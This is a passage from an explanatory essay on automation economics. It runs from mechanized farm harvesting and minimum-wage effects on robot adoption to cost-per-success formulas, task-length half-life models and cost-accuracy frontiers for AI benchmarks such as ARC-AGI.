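Farm wages in those states did not rise faster than elsewhere after the braceros left. Farmers turned to machines where they could. Tomato harvesters that roughly doubled output per worker had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers had bought one. California's growers switched to them rapidly once the program ended. Growers in Ohio, who had hardly depended on braceros, made no comparable switch. Cotton and sugar beet farming also mechanized more in exposed states, although the sugar beet data cover only one year after the program ended.

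No comparable machines existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery or pickling cucumbers, and exposed states grew less of these crops, relative to other states, for years afterward. Clemens and colleagues thus observed both limits in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. Cost had limited the use of the tomato harvester, and a strawberry harvester was not feasible.

The flat wages are consistent with the idea that expensive labor leads to automation, because the cost of a harvester limits wages much as the cost of computing does in Restrepo's model. The machine is worth buying because of the wage growers would have to pay without it, and if they switch quickly enough, that wage never appears in the records.

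### Minimum wages and robots

Studies of minimum wages measure the effect of labor costs on robots more directly. In *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China*, Fan, Hu and Tang compared neighboring Chinese cities on opposite sides of a provincial border, which have similar economies but different minimum wages. Between 2008 and 2012, a 10 percent higher minimum wage raised a firm's probability of adopting robots by 0.11 percentage points. That is a large effect relative to the average probability of 0.19 percent, but nearly all firms still had no robots.

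Between 2004 and 2007, the effect was negligible. Wages may then have been so far below the break-even point that a 10 percent rise made no difference, as with farmers whose land was much too small for a reaper. Robots also changed between the two periods, so the comparison doesn't prove this explanation.

In *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China*, Freeman, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of data on imported robots and found stronger effects in large firms and in firms that did a lot of routine work. Both results make sense if integration is a big fixed cost. A large firm can reuse one design on many production lines, and routine work needs less reprogramming.

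The effect also appears at much higher wages. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026) compared American factories across state borders, using data from 1992 to 2021, and found that a 10 percent higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8 percent relative to the average. Fortune reports that in Germany, which introduced a minimum wage in 2015, factories with many manual workers in simple, routine jobs were the most likely to respond with robots. All of these studies measure how wages change the number of robot buyers, but they don't show that a robot was cheaper than a worker in any particular factory.

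### Sewing and fruit picking

Like towel folding, sewing is hard for robots because cloth changes shape as they handle it. In 2016, the inventor of a system called Sewbo got around this by stiffening the fabric with a plastic that dissolves in water, and an ordinary industrial robot then sewed a T-shirt. This showed that a robot could do the job, but stiffening and rinsing every piece adds cost, and the robot has to compete with workers who earn a dollar or two an hour.

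Sewing is still almost absent from the robot market. The Japan Robot Association (JARA) sorts the 50,403 robots that its members shipped from July to September 2026 by use. It has categories as narrow as soldering and tightening screws, but none for sewing. Any sewing robots must be among the 7 percent listed under other or unknown uses.

Fruit picking has a different cost problem because the harvest is short. Suppose a picking robot costs $300,000, lasts five years and works 600 hours a season. Its purchase price alone comes to $100 an hour, so even before fuel and repairs, it has to pick as fast as five people who cost $20 an hour each. If its owner could move it between regions and crops for 3,000 hours a year, that would fall to $20 an hour. A factory robot on three shifts works ten times as many hours a year as a robot that picks for only one 600-hour season.

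Tomato growers avoided part of this difficulty because their harvester cleared a whole field in one pass and most of the crop went to canneries, which could accept some damage. The machine was unsuitable for the delicate fresh-market tomatoes that made up about a fifth of production. Strawberries and apples for the fresh market bruise easily and ripen unevenly, so a robot has to find each ripe fruit and pick it gently. The California startup Abundant Robotics was harvesting apples commercially by machine in New Zealand in 2019, but it closed in 2021 for lack of customers. People still pick most fresh apples and strawberries in 2026.

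### Why China installs the most robots

China seems to contradict all of this. Its factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The United States, where wages are several times higher, installed almost 38,500.

Part of the explanation is that China has far more factory workers. IFR counts 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in China, compared with 307 in the United States, 446 in Japan, 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea. The high-wage countries have more robots per worker, as the theory predicts. But the Chinese figure depends heavily on who counts as a factory worker. IFR earlier published a figure of 470 for 2023, and the figure of 166 uses updated data from China's statistics office.

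Even the lower figure doesn't fully remove the contradiction. It implies that China has about 120 million factory workers, so its factories added about 29 robots per 10,000 workers in 2025. American factories, with nearly 13 million workers, added about 30 per 10,000. China is therefore automating about as fast as the United States, even though its wages are much lower.

The payback formula shows how this can make sense for the buyer. IntelliNews' *China installs more industrial robots than rest of world combined* reports that Chinese robot makers' share of their home market rose from about 28 percent to 57 percent over a decade. Competition between local suppliers tends to lower prices. Integration also costs less where engineers earn less, since it is mostly their work. Suppose the whole system costs $50,000 instead of $100,000, and upkeep on three shifts costs $6,000 a year instead of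 $12,000. With labor at $6 an hour, the robot pays for itself in 20 months, slightly sooner than the $100,000 system does on one shift in an American factory.

Scale also helps. Electronics, car making, and metals and machinery took 254,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, according to figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Large factories in these industries can run day and night and copy one robot cell many times. India, another low-wage country with a large workforce, installed only about 10,500 robots, so low wages alone don't attract robots.

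Wages in China have risen too, and IFR expects a shrinking workforce to keep increasing demand for robots. Cheng, Jia and colleagues, writing in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, name labor costs and government policy as the two main causes of the growth in robot use there. IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credits the national robotics strategy that China began ten years ago.

The effects of policy and cost are hard to separate, because a subsidy works by lowering the buyer's cost. A 20 percent subsidy on the $50,000 system would shorten the payback from 20 months to 16 on three shifts, which would change few decisions. On a single shift, with upkeep of $4,000, the payback would fall from a little over six years to five, which might persuade some factories to buy. The subsidy doesn't reduce what the robot costs the country, so some of China's robots may cost the country more than the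 workers they replaced, even though the factories that bought them saved money.

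## Working out the cost of one successful result

The human cost is only half of the comparison. On the AI's side, leaving fixed costs aside for now, a simple division gives the cost per successful task:

*cost per successful task = cost of one attempt ÷ success rate*

If an attempt costs $2 and 40 percent of attempts succeed, a success takes 2.5 attempts and costs $5 on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calls this figure the cost-of-pass. It is infinite for a model that never succeeds, however cheap its attempts are.

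The success rate has to be specific to the task, because an average over different tasks can badly understate the cost of retrying. Suppose a model succeeds nine times in ten on one task and one time in ten on another, at $2 an attempt. The average success rate is 50 percent, which would put the cost at $4 per success. But retrying each task until it succeeds costs an average of $2.22 for the first and $20 for the second, or about $11 per success.

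Real tasks can differ this much. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of attempts overall and passed all 20 attempts on 47.5 percent of the tasks. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have passed all 20 on only about one task in 3,500. The failures were therefore concentrated in the other half of the tasks, where retrying is more expensive or doesn't work at all.

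### The cheapest option for each problem

Erol and colleagues avoid the averaging problem by working out the cost of each problem separately. They take the cheapest option for each one, choosing among all the available models and a human expert, then average these costs to get the "frontier" cost. This figure is always finite because the expert can do the work if no model can.

*Cost-of-Pass*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025. It ran each model eight times on each of up to 128 problems from six sets apiece. The table gives the highest estimate of what an expert would charge per problem, and the lowest average cost of using a single model with the expert as backup.

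| Problem set | Expert alone | Best model plus expert | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $0.02 | $0.00005 | Llama-3.1-8B (lightweight) |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | $3.50 | $0.11 | o3-mini (reasoning) |
| Questions about social bias (BBQ) | $0.10 | $0.006 | GPT-4o (large) |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | $58 | $8.07 | o1 (reasoning) |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | $12 | $0.21 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) |
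| Harder competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | $20 | $2.03 | o3-mini (reasoning) |

Erol and colleagues conclude that lightweight models are the best value for basic arithmetic, large models for knowledge and reasoning models for hard mathematics. But in the table, reasoning models also came first on graduate-level science and school word problems. Over the period, the part of the frontier cost that was falling halved about every 2.6 months for MATH-500 and about every 7.1 months for AIME.

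Most of the $2.03 AIME figure is the cost of the expert. An attempt by o3-mini cost about 2 cents and succeeded 77 percent of the time, so simple division gives less than 3 cents per success. But if the model never solved three of the 30 problems, paying an expert $20 for each adds $2 to the average, which is almost exactly the difference between the two figures. Cheaper tokens would hardly have reduced the average, while solving one more problem would have cut it by 67 cents. If the expert is paid at Indian rates, the average falls to $0.49. The frontier is also calculated as if the buyer knows in advance which problems to send to the expert. That matters little when a failed attempt costs 2 cents, but a lot when it costs hundreds of dollars.

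### Why voting rarely pays for itself

Erol and colleagues also tested ways to improve the lightweight and large models' answers by using more computing. In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. With three or four votes, this didn't lower the frontier cost on any of the six sets. In self-refinement, a model criticizes and revises its own answer. This lowered the frontier cost by 25 percent on graduate-level science and 7 percent on the bias questions, but not on the other four sets. Asking a model to estimate how many tokens it needed and stay within that budget lowered the frontier cost on all six sets, by 0.2 to 67 percent.

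Voting usually raises the cost per success. A model that is right 60 percent of the time at $1 an attempt costs $1.67 per success. If taking three votes raises its success rate to 70 percent, each success costs $4.29. Three votes triple the cost of an attempt, so they lower the cost per success only if they more than triple the success rate, which is impossible for a model that is already right at least a third of the time.

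This comparison assumes that the buyer can recognize a right answer for free and retry after a wrong one. If the buyer can't tell right from wrong, retrying is useless and voting may be worth its price. Erol and colleagues show how much this assumption matters by having Llama-3.1-8B guess at random on the multiple-choice science questions. Its cost per right answer was about a fiftieth of a cent, far below that of any model that tried to work out the answer. But the right guesses are useless to a buyer who can't identify them, so the cost per right answer has to include the cost of checking.

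One suggested remedy is to count only repeated success. *Claw-Eval* (2026) does this with three trials per task. An attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.63, but each task it solved in all three trials cost $2.67. For GLM 5 Turbo, a cheaper but less reliable model, each task solved in all three trials cost $0.58.

### What belongs in the cost of an attempt

For a language model, the cost starts with tokens:

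*cost of one attempt = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price) + tools and other charges*

Reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working toward its answer, count as output. Providers usually charge less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed and stored. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) computes its bills with separate prices for cached and uncached input. Tools such as paid databases and web searches can add fees.

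Input tokens are often the largest cost of running an agent, because the model processes the whole history again at each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the history is 100,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the model has processed about 2.5 million input tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models fixing real software bugs and found that input dominated the cost even with caching. The most expensive of four runs on the same bug typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, so a single run gives a poor estimate of the cost.

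Cutting tokens can raise the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment that removed 38 percent of the text an agent's tools returned. The cost rose 7 percent because the agent took extra steps to recover what was missing.

Failed runs often cost more than successful ones, so it helps to separate the two:

*cost per successful task = cost of a success + (cost of a failure × failures ÷ successes)*

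*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 long computer tasks. Runs of the best model, GPT-6 Astra, cost an average of $101 when they succeeded and $664 when they failed. It solved just under half the tasks, so there was slightly more than one failed run for each success, and the total cost per success was $838. Counting only the successful runs would understate that cost about eightfold. These estimates leave out the caching discount, so real bills would be lower.

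*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) counts only completed runs and reports failures separately, arguing that a combined average would describe neither group accurately. That is reasonable for comparing two tools on a job both can finish, but a buyer also pays for the failures. In that paper's tests, the median failed run used more than twice as many input tokens as the median completed one. The gap was smaller in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), where failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones.

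The buyer can limit the cost of failure by limiting how long each run lasts. Across all 15 models on the 77 long tasks, the first hour of each run accounted for 18 percent of the spending and 58 percent of the solutions. Stopping every run after an hour would have cut the cost per solution by more than two thirds, but lost 42 percent of the solutions. Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on what a person would charge to do the remaining tasks.

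### The customer's price and the provider's cost

All these figures use the prices that providers charge. What the provider itself spends on chips, electricity and staff may be higher or lower.

Suppose a person does a task for $10, an AI company charges $6 for it, and the company spends $14 doing it. The customer's cost ratio is 0.6, so the customer uses the AI. The ratio based on the company's spending is 1.4, and investors cover the company's $8 loss. The deployment will last only as long as this subsidy, unless the company's cost first falls below $10. A forecaster who looks only at the price will date the threshold too early.

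How long a low price can last depends on which costs it fails to cover. A price that covers the cost of running the model but not of training it can last as long as the model does, because the training money is already spent, though the company may struggle to pay for the next model. If the price doesn't cover the running cost, the company loses money on every task it sells.

Outsiders rarely see these costs, but the prices charged for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough indication. Several companies can sell access to the same model without having paid to train it, so competition should push the price toward the running cost. Subscription prices don't show the cost of each task, because one more task adds nothing to the subscriber's bill until they reach their limit.

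The price of using a model can also be higher than the cost of running it. A company that uses its own model pays only the running cost, so it may find a task worth automating before its customers do.

### How task length changes the cost

Longer tasks give an AI more chances to fail. In May 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule for this in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, based on 170 tasks that the evaluation group METR had given to AI agents. Under this rule, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life, which is the same as the time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50 percent of one-hour tasks, 25 percent of two-hour tasks and 12.5 percent of three-hour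 tasks. This pattern would make sense if a long task is a chain of steps and failing at any of them ruins the result.

Call the task length *t*, the half-life *h*, the AI's cost per hour of task time *c* and the person's cost per hour *w*. One attempt costs *c × t*, and a success takes *2^(t ÷ h)* attempts on average, so the AI is worth using if

*c × t × 2^(t ÷ h) ≤ w × t*

The task length *t* cancels as a multiplier but remains in the exponent. Solving for it gives the longest task worth giving to the AI:

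*longest task = h × log2(w ÷ c)*

With a half-life of one hour, a person at $120 an hour and an AI at $12 an hour, that is about 3.3 hours.

| Task length | Success rate | Average attempts | AI cost per success | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 2 | $24 | $120 |
| 2 hours | 25% | 4 | $96 | $240 |
| 3 hours | 12.5% | 8 | $288 | $360 |
| 4 hours | 6.25% | 16 | $768 | $480 |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 256 | $24,576 | $960 |

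If the AI's cost falls tenfold, to $1.20 an hour, the limit only doubles, to 6.6 hours. Another tenfold cut would add just 3.3 hours. Doubling the half-life also doubles the limit.

*Agent Economics* (Margot Stakenborg, 2026) combines Ord's rule with estimates of real costs in February 2026. The base case has a half-life of five hours, a person who costs $150 an hour and an agent that takes 80 steps per hour of task time at 22 cents each, plus an allowance for human review. The agent then costs half as much as a person on an eight-hour task, about 1.4 times as much on a 16-hour task and 40 times as much on a 40-hour task.

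Stakenborg concluded that the half-life is the only parameter that matters much, which is roughly right for tasks far beyond the limit. If computing were ten times cheaper, the 40-hour task would still cost four times what a human does, whereas doubling the half-life alone would bring it down to about 2.5 times. Stakenborg also wrote that doubling the half-life would move the break-even point from 12–16 hours to 40–60, but under the formula it only doubles, from about 15 hours to 31 before review.

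### If failure becomes less likely as the task goes on

Gus Hamilton reanalyzed METR's data and found that an agent's failure rate falls as it gets further into a task, rather than staying constant. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. Stakenborg revised the model within a day of a comment from Ord, and its accompanying calculator, *The Half-Life Tax*, lets users choose a constant or a declining failure rate.

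Hamilton's version, a Weibull curve, adds a parameter *k* to the rule, making the success rate *2^−((t ÷ h)^k)*. A *k* of 1 gives the same constant failure rate as before, and a smaller *k* makes the success rate fall more slowly on long tasks. Ord puts *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The longest worthwhile task becomes *h × (log2(w ÷ c))^(1 ÷ k)*. In Stakenborg's base case, a *k* of 0.7 raises this limit from about 15 hours to about 25.

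METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which fits slightly better than Hamilton's. In its simplest form, the odds of success are inversely proportional to the task's length, so they are 4 to 1 at a quarter of the time horizon and 1 to 4 at four times the horizon. This roughly matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80 percent success rate at 15 minutes and 50 percent at 59 minutes. With this curve, the longest worthwhile task is *h × (w ÷ c − 1)*.

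The table applies all three curves to the earlier example, with a person at $120 an hour.

| Curve | AI at $12 an hour | AI at $1.20 an hour | AI at $12, time horizon doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.3 hours | 6.6 hours | 6.6 hours |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 7.4 hours | 23 hours | 15 hours |
| Log-logistic, simplest form | 9 hours | 99 hours | 18 hours |

So the claim that cheaper computing barely helps with long tasks depends on assuming a constant failure rate. Under the other two curves, a tenfold price cut helps more than doubling the time horizon would. The curves differ most for very long and very short tasks, where there is little data, and Ord thinks it is unknown whether the Weibull or the log-logistic curve is right.

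### Retries, checkpoints and splitting

At the limit, the success rate always equals *c ÷ w*, whichever curve applies. In the example, that means ten attempts per success at $12 an hour and a hundred at $1.20. Retrying that often makes sense only if each attempt has a fresh chance of success. If the AI can do one in ten tasks of that length but never the other nine, most of the retries are wasted. This could be the case, since, as Ord points out, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can by itself make the failure rate appear to fall.

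The limit still holds despite this problem if the buyer tries the AI once and gives any failure to a person. The expected cost is then the cost of the attempt plus the chance of failure times the person's cost, which is less than the cost of using the person alone exactly when the success rate is above *c ÷ w*. But the savings are much smaller than with successful retries. With a constant failure rate, the two-hour task costs $240 for the person alone, $204 with one attempt and a human backup, and $96 with retrying until the AI succeeds. Close to the limit, even a little checking would eliminate the savings.

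The formula overstates the cost of tasks with checkpoints. It is based on a failure destroying all the work done so far, but a programmer's tests can catch a mistake and let the agent go back to the last version that worked. If a free and reliable test follows every hour of the eight-hour task, each hour takes two attempts on average and costs $24. The total is $192 instead of $24,576. Dividing the task into hours without the tests doesn't lower the cost, because all eight hours still have to go right in the same attempt.

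Checking and handing over each piece usually takes a person some time. At ten minutes a piece, the eight-hour task would cost $352, still little more than a third of the human cost. Stakenborg estimates that splitting a 24-hour task only lowers its cost from 4.3 times the human cost to between one and two times. But in Stakenborg's table a two-hour task costs $94, so twelve of them plus eleven handovers at $15 come to about $1,290, or 36 percent of the $3,600 a person would cost. The higher estimate could still be right if a lot of information gets lost between the pieces.

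A failed attempt may also produce useful partial work. On 30 of the long computer tasks, the models' average score was 0.22 when only a complete solution counted and 0.65 with credit for partial progress. If a person can finish the work instead of starting again, some of the money spent on the failed attempt is recovered. However, the formula can understate the cost of long attempts because it treats *c* as constant, while later hours cost more as the model rereads a growing history.

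Splitting works best for jobs such as repairing software, where a test can show after an hour whether the work is on track. Stakenborg names strategic planning and novel research among the tasks that are hard to split. If nobody can detect a mistake made in the third hour until the fortieth, the AI has to complete the whole task in one attempt.

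## Reading benchmark scores together with their cost

Many published benchmark results give a success rate but no cost. That was a minor omission when models answered each question once, in a few hundred words. A reasoning model can write hundreds of thousands of tokens before it answers, and its developer can take a majority vote over many attempts. More computing often raises the score, so two systems with equal scores can cost very different amounts to use.

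ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs puzzle benchmarks, concluded in a June 2025 post, *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, that accuracy scores without a cost "are marketing, not science". Its examples include Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, which each solved about 33 percent of the puzzles, though Pro cost 57 cents a puzzle and Flash 4 cents. OpenAI's o3-pro scored slightly lower than o3 and cost eight times as much.

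### How to read a cost and accuracy frontier

The usual approach is to plot systems on a chart with cost per task on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. One system dominates another if it is at least as accurate, costs no more, and is better on at least one of the two measures. The frontier consists of the systems that no other system dominates. The table shows four invented systems.

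| System | Cost per task | Accuracy | On the frontier? | Cost of each extra task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | 40% | Yes | $0.25 |
| B | $1 | 70% | Yes | $3 |
| C | $2 | 65% | No, B dominates it | – |
| D | $20 | 80% | Yes | $190 |

The last column compares each frontier system with the next cheaper one. Switching from B to D costs $19 more per task and solves ten more tasks per hundred, so each extra task solved costs $190.

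These figures also show which system to buy if a person does the tasks that the AI fails. A person who costs less than 25 cents a task should do all the work. Between 25 cents and $3, A is the best choice, between $3 and $190 it is B, and above $190 it is D. D's cost per success is only $25, which makes it look like a bargain next to a person who charges $50. But B with that person as backup costs $16 a task on average, and D with the same backup costs $30. (All of this assumes that the buyer can spot a failure for free.)

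Charts usually show cost on a logarithmic axis because costs range from under a cent to thousands of dollars. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects each model's points at different levels of reasoning, and according to its notes, these lines typically flatten as thinking time grows.

A frontier can also rule out a whole product. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) plotted fifteen settings of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which comes in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. Six settings were off the frontier, including every Terra setting. A buyer could always find a Luna or Sol setting that was better than Terra for the same money or as good for less.

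### What o3's puzzle scores cost

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, published the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2019 to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o scored only 5 percent in 2024.

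On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported results for a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. At the low-computing setting, o3 made six attempts and used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, and scored 75.7 percent. At the high setting, it made 1,024 attempts and used about 57 million tokens per puzzle, and scored 87.5 percent.

OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so its cost had to be estimated. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted a first estimate of $6,677 for the low setting on 400 public puzzles, or about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025, ARC Prize instead based its estimate on the price of o1-pro, which was about ten times as high. In December 2025, it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

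| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Low setting, per puzzle | High setting, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The December 2024 row and the $34,000 come from multiplying the tokens by the price. *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) gives rounder figures of about $3,000 and $30,000 for the high setting. o3 did the same work in every row. One line of ARC Prize's table still seems to use the March price, because it lists the low setting at $167 for a public puzzle and $26 for an unpublished one, although the public puzzles took fewer tokens.

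ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 to solve each puzzle. For each puzzle solved, the low setting cost about 5 times as much as a person at the first price, 53 times at the second and 7 times at the third. o3 was too expensive at all three prices, but a forecast of when it would match the human cost would vary greatly depending on which price was used. The extra accuracy of the high setting was far worse value. At the latest price, the high setting cost $453,000 more than the low setting for the 100 puzzles and solved about 12 more, or about $38,000 for each extra solution.

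OpenAI did not sell the preview at any of these prices. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model that used less computing per question, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). It scored 41 percent at low effort and 53 percent at medium.

Other models soon reached the preview's scores for much less. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 percent at 49 cents a puzzle in November 2025. That is 66 cents per success, about an eighth of the human cost, so AI crossed the threshold for these puzzles within eleven months of o3's first demonstration. Also in November, a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the high setting's 87.5 percent, presumably for about $44 a puzzle, according to the same post.

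ARC Prize's *Results* shows that GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 had all reached 98.5 percent by November 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent. *Results* has no cost column, so Gemini 3 Pro's 49 cents is more useful to compare with o3's low setting.

Costs may have fallen partly because hundreds of these puzzles have been public for years and developers can train on similar ones. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a very small model, trained on puzzles of this kind, that costs less than a tenth of a cent per puzzle. A low cost on grid puzzles is weak evidence of what a model would cost at paid work.

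### How leaderboards report cost

ARC Prize now reports a cost with each score it verifies. Its testing policy is to use the provider's public prices, run each test once and spend no more than $10,000 on a run. Models get no tools, such as web search or code execution, unless the published settings specify them.

Much of the push to report what AI agents cost came from Princeton. *AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, argued that researchers should judge agents on accuracy and cost together. It found that some elaborate coding agents cost far more than simple methods, such as asking the model again, but were no more accurate.

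Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built a standard test that reports accuracy together with cost. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons, so a buyer who pays for the highest setting may get a system that is no more accurate than a cheaper one.

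A higher score can also cost less. ARC-AGI-3, the newest ARC Prize benchmark, consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent for $26,098 at maximum effort in the standard test, but 35.2 percent for $49,791 with reasoning turned off. This is likely because a player that hasn't worked out the rules keeps making moves, and every move costs money.

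Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes the best-known cost figures for general use. Its *Comparison of Models* shows that in November 2026 its Intelligence Index combined nine evaluations, including office work, coding and physics. The company reports both the average cost per task and the cost of running the whole index. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 4.8 at $1.78 a task and Claude Fable 5 at $3.25. The Decoder reported that a full run cost $4,970 for Opus and $9,940 for Fable, and that Fable scored 5.7 percent higher. Both models can be on the frontier, and whether Fable is worth twice the money depends on how much Opus's extra failures would cost the buyer.

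Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of later models too. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored the same on the index as GPT-5.6 Sol and used fewer tokens, but it cost more overall because its price per token was 2.5 times as high, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. On Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents, Astra scored two points higher than Sol at about the same cost, according to a passage that Willison quotes. It also matched Fable 5 there for less than half the cost per task. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than its Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17 percent less per task, Artificial Analysis (2026) found.

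The index can't show whether any of these models is past the deployment threshold, because it doesn't include what it would cost to have a person do the same tasks. It also uses list prices, so K2 Horizon and Command A+ appear at $0.00 even though someone has to pay for the chips they run on.

### Physics calculations for under $3

A recent theoretical physics test, *TheoPhysEval* (Ramesh Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), allows a rough comparison with people. It contains 50 unpublished research problems with answers that a model can't guess. Most of them extend a known result with known techniques. One, for example, is to redo in four dimensions a calculation that an earlier paper did in five. The four-dimensional version took one of that paper's authors about a day. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while experts in neighboring fields would need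 much longer.

The agents could search the web and write code. There was no limit on spending, but the testers stopped most tasks after eight hours.

| Agent's model | Solved, of 50 | Cost per problem | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.33 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $4.81 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $1.90 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | $0.75 | $1.39 |
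| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $6.23 | $14.84 |

Astra dominates Opus and GLM. Gemini is on the frontier because no cheaper model solves as many problems, but it is a poor choice. Randomly sending 73 percent of the problems to Astra and the rest to DeepSeek would cost the same as using Gemini and solve about 86 percent of all the problems, compared with Gemini's 68 percent.

DeepSeek has the lowest cost per solved problem, but it leaves 23 problems unsolved. If an expert costs $600 a day and needs a full day for each leftover problem, the average cost per problem is about $277 with DeepSeek and $14 with Astra. On the same assumptions, Astra's cost ratio for the problems it solved is about 0.004. Astra would still have the lower average cost if the expert worked twice as fast or charged half as much.

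The comparison covers only one stage of research. Physicists had already chosen the questions and stated them precisely, which Ramesh Chandra and colleagues consider a large part of the job and one that current agents do less well. The physicists also had reference answers to check against, though in several cases where Astra had seemed to be wrong, the experts found mistakes in their own solutions.

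### Whether to cap spending

A spending cap keeps testing affordable for a small nonprofit and stops a rich developer from winning by spending more. But when the cap covers a whole run, the limit per task depends on the number of tasks rather than on what a person would charge. With $10,000, ARC Prize can spend $100 on each of 100 grid puzzles or $182 on each of 55 games.

Price changes can also affect whether a result falls within the cost limit. o3's low-setting run on the 100 puzzles cost about $2,000 at the first price, which was within the limit, then about $20,000 at the second, which was over it, and $2,680 at the third.

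ARC Prize doesn't always keep to its cap. Its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 went over $10,000 on ARC-AGI-3, and announces a maximum per game for later tests. All twelve of the GPT-6 Astra results it later published cost more than $17,000. Astra scored 99.9 percent in its best run, so leaving these results out would have hidden one of the year's biggest advances. For questions about deployment, a cap tied to the human cost of each task would make more sense, because an employer has no reason to pay more than that for ordinary work.

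People have similar arguments about test settings. Astra scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own tools for managing long conversations, but at most 62.7 percent with the standard setup. The Decoder quotes Chollet as accepting such differences between providers "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

### Which prices to use

The human price is uncertain because it depends on the hourly rate assumed. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 a game, plus $5 for each game they finished. If Astra's best run covered 55 games, as the Opus test did, it cost $342 a game, about 19 times the pay for a finished game. But the session fee works out to about $77 an hour, part of which pays people for coming in to be tested. At $20 an hour, a ten-minute game would cost $3.33, and Astra would be about 100 times as expensive.

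ARC Prize also prices the energy a player's brain uses as if it were electricity, at 0.067 cents a game, and calls this a closer comparison with AI. This is a reasonable way to compare the efficiency of brains and computers, but it doesn't help an employer, who has to pay wages. The AI's price also covers much more than power, including chips and the provider's staff.

The price of the AI depends on how the buyer pays. *Beyond the Library* (2026) tested a system that writes mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check. It reports that the system cost less than $5 a problem on a flat-rate subscription and would have cost about $29 a problem at list prices. A single researcher can fairly use the lower figure, but a company with thousands of problems should use the higher one because it would soon hit the subscription's limits.

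Published costs for such proof systems are also calculated in different ways. *h1* (2026) points out that some are totals divided by all 672 problems in the benchmark, others are costs per solved problem, and one leaves out attempts made before the problem statements were corrected.

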